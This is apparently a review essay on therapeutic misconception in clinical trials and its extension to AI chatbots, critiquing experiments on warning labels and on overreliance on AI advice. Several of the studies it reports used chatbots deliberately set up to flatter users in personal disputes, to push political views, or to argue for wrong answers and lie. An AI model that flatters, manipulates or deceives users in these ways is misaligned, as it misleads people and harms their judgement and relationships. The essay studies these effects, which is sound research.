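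This choice greatly affects prevalence. The 2004 figures imply that 69 of the 139 people with a misconception were counted only because they had an unreasonable expectation of benefit. Without that criterion, the rate falls from 62% to 31%.

The narrower definition also fits the original case badly. The woman in the borderline personality study knew that the project was meant to compare treatments. Under the one-sentence definition alone, she would not have a therapeutic misconception, although she might under the group's item on strict protocols. The definition uses "understand" where the earlier one used "appreciate", and she understood the study's purpose without appreciating how it applied to her.

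The wording of a question can also mislead participants. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* raises the possibility that people who are asked about a study's purpose think they are being asked why they joined. A patient who answers "to help me get better" may then be accurately describing her motives. An interviewer can check with a follow-up question, but a ticked box on a form doesn't show how she understood the question.

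### One sentence, four possible meanings

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer joins a phase I trial, an early study that mainly tests a drug's safety and dose. She tells an interviewer, "This drug is going to work for me." Her words could reflect at least four states of mind.

| What she believes | Name |
|---|---|
| The researchers chose this drug for her and will adjust it until it works | Therapeutic misconception |
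| The trial is an experiment, but most people in it will get better | Therapeutic misestimation |
| Few people in the trial will get better, but she will be one of them | Unrealistic optimism |
| Her chances are as poor as anyone's, and she wants to keep her spirits up | Hope |

Christine Grady and her colleague Horng proposed the term therapeutic misestimation in 2003 for cases where participants greatly overestimate their chance of benefit or underestimate the risks. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that in phase I cancer trials run through a US National Cancer Institute programme, tumours responded on scans in 4.2% of patients between 1974 and 1982, and in 12.2% between 2000 and 2019. A participant today who puts her chance of a response at 50% would overestimate it about fourfold, and she could do so while knowing perfectly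 well that she is in an experiment.

Horng and Grady consider misconception an ethical problem in every case, because the participant has mistaken one kind of activity for another. How much misestimation matters depends on its size and on the person. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the risk that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips, when a standard treatment would spare them. Her misestimation could be worse for her than a vague idea of what research is for, which is one reason to doubt that misconception always matters more.

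Unrealistic optimism is about the participant's own prospects. Heynemann and colleagues, drawing on work by Jansen and others, describe it as a bias about a particular event, which can distort a decision, and distinguish it from a generally optimistic disposition. It is the clearest match for a failure of appreciation in this table, because the woman can state the odds correctly but doesn't believe they apply to her. Misestimation is a failure of understanding if somebody told her the figures and she can't repeat them, and a failure of disclosure if nobody told her.

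Hope need not be a mistake. *The role of therapeutic optimism in recruitment to a clinical trial* describes it as a positive emotional state, a desire for a particular outcome, which may help people cope with uncertainty. It also discusses the worry that wanting a cure can affect how someone interprets information about a study, so hope can lead to false belief. In *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials*, Sisk and Kodish propose placing all these errors on a continuum instead of in separate categories. A continuum probably better reflects how patients think, though an interviewer still has to decide what a given patient needs to be told.

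"I hope it isn't by chance" is a real example of the difficulty. By itself, the remark expresses a fairly natural wish. It became evidence of a misconception only when the woman went on to conclude that her study did not use chance.

### The ten-item scale

Because long interviews are expensive, Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012) developed a questionnaire in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*. They asked 220 participants in trials at four American medical centres to rate how far they agreed with each of 28 statements. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that people tend to answer alike, and discarded the statements that fitted poorly, which left ten in three closely related groups.

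Each answer scores from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 10 to 50, and a higher total means more misconception. Psychiatric News prints a sample item from each group, which in substance are:

- Individualisation: the study's design gives everyone the type and amount of treatment that best fits his or her needs.
- Benefit: a researcher's most important task is to make sure that the research helps the people taking part.
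- Purpose: the study exists to give each person who enrols the best treatment available.

To check the scale, the researchers also interviewed participants and judged from the transcripts who had a misconception. They judged that 101 people did, which they report as 50.5%, implying a base of 200 rather than 220. By type, 35% had a misconception about benefit, 24.5% about individualisation and 15% about purpose. Counting only mistakes about purpose, the core of Henderson and colleagues' definition, would have given less than a third of the overall rate.

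The scale agreed only modestly with the interviews. A randomly chosen participant with a misconception would score higher than one without about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the best cut-off, the scale correctly identified 72% of people with a misconception and 61% of those without. At these rates, it would flag about 112 of 200 people, of whom 73 had a misconception according to the interviews and 39 did not. It would miss another 28 who had one.

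Appelbaum and colleagues accept that the scale cannot show that a particular person has a misconception. It is more useful for comparing groups. Christopher and colleagues used it to test a video explaining the science behind trials, and treated a five-point difference between groups as meaningful.

The sample items are also weak measures of appreciation because all three are about the study or researchers in general, not about what will happen to the participant herself. The woman in the borderline personality study knew that assignment was random, so she might have rejected the first item and still kept her belief about her own pills. Her interviewer found that belief by asking how her medication would be selected. This difference in questions may partly explain why the scale and the interviews disagree, although errors in the interviews would have the same effect.

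### Why more facts may not help

Lidz, Appelbaum and their colleagues trace the misconception partly to the frame in which people hear about a trial. A patient considering a study has an illness, a doctor and a history of treatment. Christopher and colleagues describe how she fits what the researchers tell her into that personal frame and sees the trial as a continuation of her care. The researchers have a scientific frame, in which the same procedures exist to test a hypothesis.

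This account explains how someone can learn a fact without changing her expectations. Suppose a patient hears that a computer will assign her to one of two drugs. The researchers mean that nobody will consider her case when choosing. But her own doctor referred her, and she believes doctors do what is best for their patients, so she may conclude that both drugs must suit her, or that somebody will step in if she is assigned the wrong one. Grisso's instructions to raters mention a real case in which some participants said that everyone in the study would get the same treatment. This sounds like a correct description of a fixed protocol, but they meant that everyone would get the best treatment.

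If the account is right, a longer consent form would give the patient more details to fit into the same frame. Explaining why trials need chance and fixed doses might work better, because it would give her a different frame. Christopher and colleagues based their video on this idea, and viewers scored lower on the ten-item scale. The result fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the video also gave viewers more information and the scale doesn't measure which frame a person is using.

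Patients also get the personal frame partly from doctors and researchers. Appelbaum points to trials with acronyms such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL, and to researchers who avoid the word "experiment". Heynemann and colleagues quote American cancer guidelines that call a clinical trial the best management for any patient with cancer. They also describe an audit of requests to admit patients who did not meet the entry criteria for phase I trials. The most common reason doctors gave was to let the patient benefit from treatment. When a patient mistakes a trial for treatment, the cause may lie at least partly in what her doctor told her.

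### From trials to therapy chatbots

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, extend the concept to mental health chatbots. Their main example is Jane, an invented patient with depression and anxiety who can no longer afford weekly sessions. Her therapist offers her a chatbot that will monitor her moods, provide exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and send an alert if she gets worse. The therapist says the chatbot's main role is to support the existing treatment plan. Jane comes to trust the chatbot and confides in it. When she later has suicidal thoughts, it offers exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, and Jane is disappointed that it could not give her proper care.

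Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon argue that users can arrive at such a misconception by four routes:

- Marketing. Companies advertise their apps in the language of therapy while denying that they provide it. The website of Woebot, a popular chatbot, stated that it should not replace clinical care, but also pointed out that traditional care isn't always there when people need it.
- A bond with the chatbot. Warm, humanlike replies lead users to feel that they have an ally, and to expect the understanding and confidentiality of a human therapist.
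- Bias. Developers may train a chatbot on data that leaves out some groups, whose members expect suitable help and get poor advice.
- Autonomy. Users believe that they are taking charge of their own mental health, while the chatbot may isolate them and does nothing about causes such as unaffordable care.

The first two routes most closely resemble the original misconception. An app that uses the vocabulary of therapy, like a trial named MIRACL, encourages people to interpret its disclaimers as if they were receiving treatment. Bias is different because a user who gets bad advice from a badly trained chatbot has encountered a product defect. If she made a mistake, it was overestimating the product's quality, which would be called misestimation in a trial.

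Jane expected too much of the chatbot, but she did not obviously mistake its purpose, so her case is also unclear. Her therapist had told her that it would provide some therapy, and it did what its makers had programmed it to do.

The analogy is weakest on this point. A trial has a goal that can conflict with the participant's care, and the core of the misconception is failing to recognize that goal. A therapy chatbot need not have such a goal. The nearest equivalent, which Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon mention, is the company's commercial interest, for example in selling what users confide. A user who believes an app exists only for her benefit, when it also exists to collect her data, makes much the same mistake as a trial participant with the misconception. A user who merely overestimates how good the app is makes a different mistake.

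Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how many users have such beliefs. Little other work has done so. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, examined 119 articles and found two that mentioned therapeutic misconception, both conceptual. Chan and Tse (2026), in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, collected data from 69 secondary school students in Hong Kong who tried chatbots in a course on AI and wrote about whether they would open up to one. Only 18 fully supported the idea and 28 opposed it, many because they felt a chatbot lacks empathy. Chan and Tse used therapeutic misconception to interpret what the students wrote but did not measure it with a scale or a structured interview, so their study does not show how common it is.

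The most suggestive observation comes from a study of Woebot cited by Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon. Woebot reminded its users that it was not a real person, yet they formed a bond with it and felt that it was "a real person that showed concern". They may have made the same mistake as the woman who could define "random". They could equally have been speaking figuratively, knowing exactly what they were talking to. Only asking them what they expected Woebot to do for them would distinguish these explanations.

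## What changes when people are told an AI system's limits

Woebot reminded all its users that it was not a person, so nobody can say how they would have behaved without the reminder. An experiment can show the effect of a warning by giving it to a random subset of participants and comparing them with the rest. To test appreciation, it should also confirm that the warned group understood the warning, because someone who skipped it isn't an informed user. Where the AI's answers can be right or wrong, the experiment should include both right and wrong answers to measure underreliance as well as overreliance. The experiments so far meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

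### Banners about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, partly because American lawmakers have been considering labels as a way to protect users. Each of the 2,610 participants had been through a dispute similar to one of four that the researchers described, over matters such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Participants discussed their dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

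One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- Basic: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- Sycophancy: the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- Impact: the sycophancy banner, plus a sentence about the harm that such behaviour does to people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner made no detectable difference to any measure. The sycophancy and impact banners slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Moral trust fell by 0.18 with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the impact banner. Trust in the chatbot's performance and its perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either banner. These effects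 are small. A d of 0.18 means that the average person without a banner had more moral trust in the chatbot than about 57% of the warned group, where 50% would mean no difference. Warned participants were also a little less inclined to use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood and cared for.

The researchers then asked participants whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. No banner had a statistically significant effect on these answers. The answers measure the chatbot's influence on participants' opinions and intentions, but not on their behaviour, since nobody recorded who apologised.

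A non-significant result can mean that a warning does nothing or that the experiment was too small to tell. To distinguish these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues set a rule in advance. If the whole 95% confidence interval lay below an improvement of 0.15, they would conclude that the banner had no meaningful benefit. If it lay entirely above zero, they would conclude that the banner helped. Any other result would be inconclusive. The table applies this rule, with signs changed so that a positive number is always an improvement.

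| Banner | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Less sure of being in the right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the boundary |
| Sycophancy | Less sure of being in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Undecided |
| Impact | Less sure of being in the right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Undecided |
| Basic | More willing to repair | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
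| Sycophancy | More willing to repair | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Undecided |
| Impact | More willing to repair | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six results support the conclusion that a banner was useless, and one of those is for the basic banner, which doesn't mention sycophancy. The abstract's claim that the labels do not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence is accurate, but the intervals don't support the stronger claim in the results section that none of them reduced it.

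The gap between perception and influence is also less clear than the title suggests. The impact banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is significant, but they are almost the same size. To show that warnings affect perception more than influence, the researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects.

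The experiment also does not show how much the chatbot's sycophancy influenced people in the first place, because every participant talked to the sycophantic version. Earlier work compared such a chatbot with one that did not flatter its users, and found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. Without that comparison in the same experiment, a reduction of 0.09 could be a large part of the influence or hardly any of it.

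Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the banners had so little effect. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, and the banners didn't change that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them, which is close to a failure of appreciation. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

### A warning about persuasion

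Three months later, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found nearly the opposite in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans talk for at least three exchanges with a language model that was trying to change their political views. The first of their two studies used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 questions adapted from a long-running survey of American voters.

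Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second study, another group read the same warning plus a statement of which side the model would argue in their conversation.

Without a warning, people's answers moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the model was pushing. Warnings cut this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

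Pooled across both studies, the warnings reduced the movement by about 2 points out of 100, a smaller effect than the percentage suggests. Some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion, because the model usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the before-and-after change is not a clean measure of persuasion, though the comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound because the warnings were assigned at random.

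The two experiments conflict less than they appear to when their effects are measured in standard deviations. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, a 2-point shift would be a d of 0.1, about the size of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Orchinik and Rand were better able to detect a small effect because they asked for each person's view before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards, so differences between people that had nothing to do with the chatbot added noise.

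The trust results are also not direct opposites, because one experiment measured trust in the chatbot that participants had just used and the other measured trust in generative AI as a whole. A person can lose some trust in a particular flattering chatbot without changing her view of the technology.

The experiments still differ in what warned users had to do to resist the AI. Orchinik and Rand's model mostly disagreed with its users, so a warned user could discount its arguments and keep her existing opinion. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with its users, so a warned user had to seriously consider that she had behaved badly, with nobody in the conversation arguing for that. Perhaps warnings help people hold on to what they already believe more than they help them question it. Neither experiment was set up to test this, but it would explain both results.

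The specific disclosure is particularly relevant to appreciation because it explains that the warning applies to the reader's own conversation and how, which the general warning leaves her to work out. If failing to make that connection were the main obstacle, the specific disclosure should have worked much better. It reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, and the difference was far from statistically significant. But with about 1,200 people split between three groups, both estimates were uncertain by more than 3 points either way, so the study could have missed a real advantage.

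These studies are also limited as evidence about appropriate reliance, because contested political questions usually have no right answer to accept or wrong one to reject. The warning could have made people better at ignoring one-sided arguments, or just harder to move by any argument. Orchinik and Rand say future work should check whether such warnings also weaken useful persuasion, for example by a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories.

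### Warnings about wrong answers

Experiments with a known correct answer can show whether people recognise an AI system's errors or just distrust it in general. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three such experiments, which used an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples with dark and light cells and classified each sample as positive or negative according to which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI system displayed a recommendation above the picture. The recommendation was wrong for ten samples, which all had the same 60–40 split between the colours, and right for the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the system.

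In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but received no recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI system always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups of almost equal size.

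| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

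The first two experiments suggest that warnings help. Telling people that 20% of the recommendations were wrong more than halved their errors while they were using the AI, though the difference from the uninformed group was significant only in the second half of that stage. The general warning in the second experiment worked about as well. Neither warning made people reject much more of the good advice, since their errors stayed low on the samples where the AI was right.

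The third experiment used the same general warning as the second and recruited from the same website, but the warned group did hardly better than the unwarned one while the AI was on. Both groups did far worse than people working alone, who misclassified only 4% of these samples. So nearly all participants could have classified the samples correctly by looking at them, and many who had read that AI systems make mistakes still followed the wrong label.

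Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning nevertheless protected people after the AI was switched off. Their evidence is that the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than the group that had never used AI, while the warned group did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant. Their advice to emphasise the risk of error over accuracy has the same weakness. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read "80% correct", but not significantly fewer. Both differences are in the expected direction and may be real, but these experiments don't establish them.

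The samples were easy to check, since participants only had to look at the picture under each recommendation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used much harder questions. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered on their own, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good or bad at random, and participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

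One group saw a disclaimer under every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the LSAT questions, it improved both kinds of error:

| LSAT questions | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (overreliance) | 56% | 44% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI's was right (underreliance) | 34% | 29% |

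These figures leave out cases in which the participant had already chosen the AI's answer, because there was no decision to observe. Bo and colleagues summarized the results by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. With the disclaimer, the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase, so these participants did not merely become more distrustful.

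The benefit was less clear in the jar task. People could move their estimates part of the way towards the AI's, so Bo and colleagues used three definitions of reliance, ranging from any movement at all to a near-complete switch. The disclaimer reduced overreliance under all three, but the reduction was significant only for a near-complete switch, where overreliance fell from 32% to 21%. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio under any definition.

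Bo and colleagues also tested two other changes to the advice. One highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and the other left out the final answer so that participants had to work it out. On the LSAT questions, these reduced overreliance further than the disclaimer did, to 38% and 37%, but underreliance rose to 48% and 42%. The increases in underreliance were not significant, though they fit the familiar pattern of people rejecting good and bad advice alike. Of the twelve comparisons of the ratio across the three changes and two tasks, only the one for the disclaimer on the LSAT was significant. One such result in twelve could easily be luck, so the finding needs to be replicated.

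Participants in this experiment were also unusually engaged. They had to think about each question before seeing the advice, and Bo and colleagues say this may have reduced overreliance by itself. A disclaimer can prompt people to compare an answer with their own only if they already have one. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the disclaimer's effect would last, because people learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer.

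Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a more detailed explanation than a one-line notice. They gave 19 Estonian students in their last year of school a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. Another 17 read only a general introduction. Both groups then attempted eight mathematical puzzles designed for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a solution from ChatGPT, and the students decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong.

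| | General introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions (overreliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right solutions (underreliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in overreliance was not significant, but the increase in underreliance was. Since half the solutions were right, the students who read the full text made the correct decision about 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the others, which suggests the lesson did more harm than good.

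With 36 students, though, the experiment could not have found a moderate benefit. Overreliance fell by 7 points, but the reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru give a p-value of 0.236, which fits a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about 0.47. They doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced overreliance too, but the experiment cannot rule out that reduction.

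The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, but they set no minimum reading time for the shorter text. If hasty readers also tend to accept solutions too quickly, removing them from only one group would have made the full text look more effective than it was.

Other researchers have had better results with short texts. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which overreliance fell when a short text warned participants that the system performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot such as ChatGPT differently.

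### Whether anyone understood the warning

An experiment on warnings can answer two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how a warning affects everyone who is shown it, including those who don't read it. A developer deciding whether to display a banner needs to know this, so it is right to count all users. The other is whether people who know a limit still overrely on the system. To answer that, researchers have to establish who knows the limit. Consent assessors check for this kind of knowledge before they test appreciation, but the five experiments did much less to check for it.

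| Experiment | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Attention during the survey |
| Orchinik and Rand | Attention, and that the participant was not a bot |
| Vicente and Matute | That participants could do the task; in the third experiment, also whether they knew the AI had been on |
| Bo and colleagues | Attention during the survey |
| Puppart and Aru | How much better informed the students felt after reading |

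An attention check shows that participants are reading the survey, but it doesn't show that they took in a particular sentence. So when participants in any of these experiments accepted a wrong answer despite a warning, they may have understood the warning but failed to apply it, or they may never have noticed it.

Vicente and Matute's first experiment came closer to testing understanding, although they didn't intend it to. Afterwards, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27% on average, while those who had read the equivalent "80% correct" estimated 35%. Some of the second group had probably forgotten the figure, misread it or failed to convert it into an error rate. But the question doesn't separate what people remembered reading from what they had observed in 60 trials, and the group given no figure came closest to the true rate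 of 17%.

Puppart and Aru asked the students to rate, on a four-point scale, whether the text had left them better informed. Students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it than those who read the short introduction. For its limitations and risks, the average rating was 2.95 with the full text and 2.77 with the short introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore cannot show that informed students overrely on ChatGPT, because there is no good evidence that the text informed them about its limits. A comprehension test might have shown that it did, since students' ratings of how informed they felt may not match what they learned.

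The students may have learned little about the limits because they already knew them, as Puppart and Aru suggest. If so, both groups were informed, and the small difference in overreliance between them doesn't show whether knowledge helps. Any recent experiment on warnings has the same problem. Chatbots have carried notices about mistakes for years, and about half of Bo and colleagues' participants used a chatbot at least weekly. A control group that gets no warning in the laboratory has usually seen one elsewhere. If a new warning then changes nothing, people may be ignoring what they know, or the warning may have added nothing to what they knew.

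Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants, including those in the control group, to explain the relevant limit before the task. They could then compare people who explained it correctly with people who did not, and check whether the warning changed how many people could explain it. Some participants should skip the question, because it is itself a reminder of the limit.

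### The wider record on general warnings

The review by Blanchard and colleagues covers different experiments from those above, except for Bo and colleagues'. It includes a randomised trial by Kıyak and others in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and some did not, and the notice made no difference to how they took the advice. This is the most direct test of the notice that most users see, and its participants had more medical knowledge than an ordinary patient would.

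The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues on AI-written misinformation. Telling people beforehand that AI is an unreliable source made them more skeptical of it in general, but false information still influenced their reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues reported a similar pattern for flattery.

Because of such results, Blanchard and colleagues ranked general warnings below descriptions of where a particular system fails. They called the evidence on warnings "weak and mixed". That still seems right with the newer experiments included, though with more emphasis on "mixed", since warnings roughly halved the effect of political persuasion and reduced errors in two of the three tissue experiments.

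In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a disclaimer reduced overreliance on advice about LSAT questions, but participants who saw it rated the advice's accuracy about as highly as those who didn't. The experiment has been described as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That reading is too pessimistic, because the disclaimer did nearly the reverse.

In each of the favourable results, warned users had something other than the AI's output to go by. People who resisted persuasion had an opinion before the conversation began, those classifying tissue could see the sample, and those answering LSAT questions had already chosen an answer. But someone asking a chatbot whether she behaved badly towards a friend has only her own account of the quarrel, and the chatbot is agreeing with that account. Having an independent source is also not enough, since people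 in the third tissue experiment could see the sample and the warning still did little.

Researchers have mostly recorded only the final decision, so it is hard to say more about what changes. In their table of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues mark all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. The researchers often designed a warning to make people skeptical, saw a change in reliance and inferred that skepticism had caused it. If reliance did not change, they could not tell whether people had never doubted the answer, had doubted it without checking, or had checked and missed the mistake.

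Some studies also gave participants little opportunity to check the AI's answers. Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult outside sources, so a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice could at most make them think harder. Puppart and Aru recorded how long students took to decide whether to use each solution, an indirect sign of checking. The full text did not make them slower. In both groups together, students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right solutions rejected more of them. Students evidently spent the extra time doubting ChatGPT as well as checking whether it was right.

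## Whether people act on their own doubts about an AI system

Watching a chatbot get four questions wrong in a row gives someone better grounds for doubt than a warning banner could. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people that experience in one arm of their experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They then recorded what participants thought of the assistant and whether they followed its advice.

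Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it to argue for the answer they assigned and to lie if that helped.

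The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. All participants had read that the assistant "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, so these experiments had no unwarned group. Participants received no reward for correct answers.

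In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Among those whose assistant had been wrong on the first four questions, 61% still adopted its answer to the fifth. In a survey at the end, this group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 in the group whose assistant had been right every time. They also rated how often it had said things that were wrong at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 in the other group.

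### Whether following the assistant was a mistake

The abstract gives a much lower figure, 21%, for people who followed a consistently wrong assistant despite feedback. That figure comes from the third experiment, which used a different kind of final question. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Final advice | Feedback | Record: 4 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 0 of 4 right |
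|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were least sure of | True for about half | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were least sure of | True for about half | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The one they were surest of and had right | Always false | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The one they were surest of and had right | Always false | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants' initial confidence in their answer to the final question averaged 21% in the first experiment and 95% in the third. A person who is nearly guessing will often change her answer for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time, and someone with complete confidence never. On that assumption, about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment and about 3% in the third. The always-wrong assistant therefore beat chance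 by 21 points in one and 18 in the other, so its influence was much more alike than the raw figures suggest. (The 18-point excess was not statistically significant.)

In the third experiment, everyone who switched gave up a right answer, so the 21% is a rate of overreliance. The 61% is not a rate of overreliance, because the researchers chose at random whether the final question would be one the participant had got right or wrong. The assistant contradicted the participant either way, so its advice was right about half the time, even in the group where it had been wrong in every earlier conversation. Across all three groups, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

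Jones and colleagues do not split the 61% into true and false advice, but their figures for the other groups allow an approximate split. The always-wrong group seems to have followed false advice about three times in four and true advice about half the time. That would make overreliance worse than the 61% suggests, though the estimate rests on fewer than 40 people.

Participants could not know which kind of advice they were getting, so their choices should also be judged by what they had reason to expect. On a two-choice question, anyone who expected an assistant that had always been wrong to stay wrong should have picked the opposite of its answer. But four wrong answers may not have justified that expectation. If a student had previously seen ten chatbot answers, eight of them right, four more wrong ones would bring the total to 8 right out of 14, or 57%, which is still slightly better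 than guessing. The students in this group were also unsure why the assistant was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

The low ratings suggest that they had lowered their expectations further than that. However, Jones and colleagues collected the ratings after the last conversation, when they had already told participants the answer. Many of the group had just learned that the assistant had misled them again, after they had followed it again, so they may have had a higher opinion of it while they were deciding. The 2.5 rating is also a prediction of their own behaviour, and people predict their use of AI poorly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people underestimated how often they would use it.

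At least some participants followed the assistant and then, minutes later, said they probably wouldn't follow it. The people who refused its advice may have given most of the low ratings. But even if all of them had given the lowest possible score, the average among those who followed the assistant could not have been much above 3.5, which is below the middle of the scale.

### What feedback changed

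In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, so they never learned the correct answers. About nine in ten followed the final advice, and the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and confirmed the pattern.

In the second experiment, students without feedback still rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0). In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with students who had no feedback, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet in the fifth conversation, the students who had resisted several false answers were no warier than the rest. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to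 conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

These students doubted particular answers but did not carry that doubt over to the next one. Someone who interviews patients about consent would be more familiar with the reverse, in which a patient accepts a general fact but believes it doesn't apply to her.

In the third experiment, feedback lowered the rate at which students followed the assistant with the bad record from 48% to 21%, but raised the rate for the assistant with the good record from 38% to 67%. The assistant with the good record was wrong in the last conversation, so two-thirds of the students who had received feedback on it abandoned a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. They had learned accurately how reliable the assistant had been so far, but this misled them because they had no way to tell that its last answer was different.

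To test whether conversation mattered, the researchers gave some students in the same experiment only a one-line message with the assistant's answer. Among those who got feedback, 25% adopted the final answer after a good record and 6% after a bad one. Conversation made the assistant far more persuasive, but by the researchers' main measure, the record had a similar effect in both formats.

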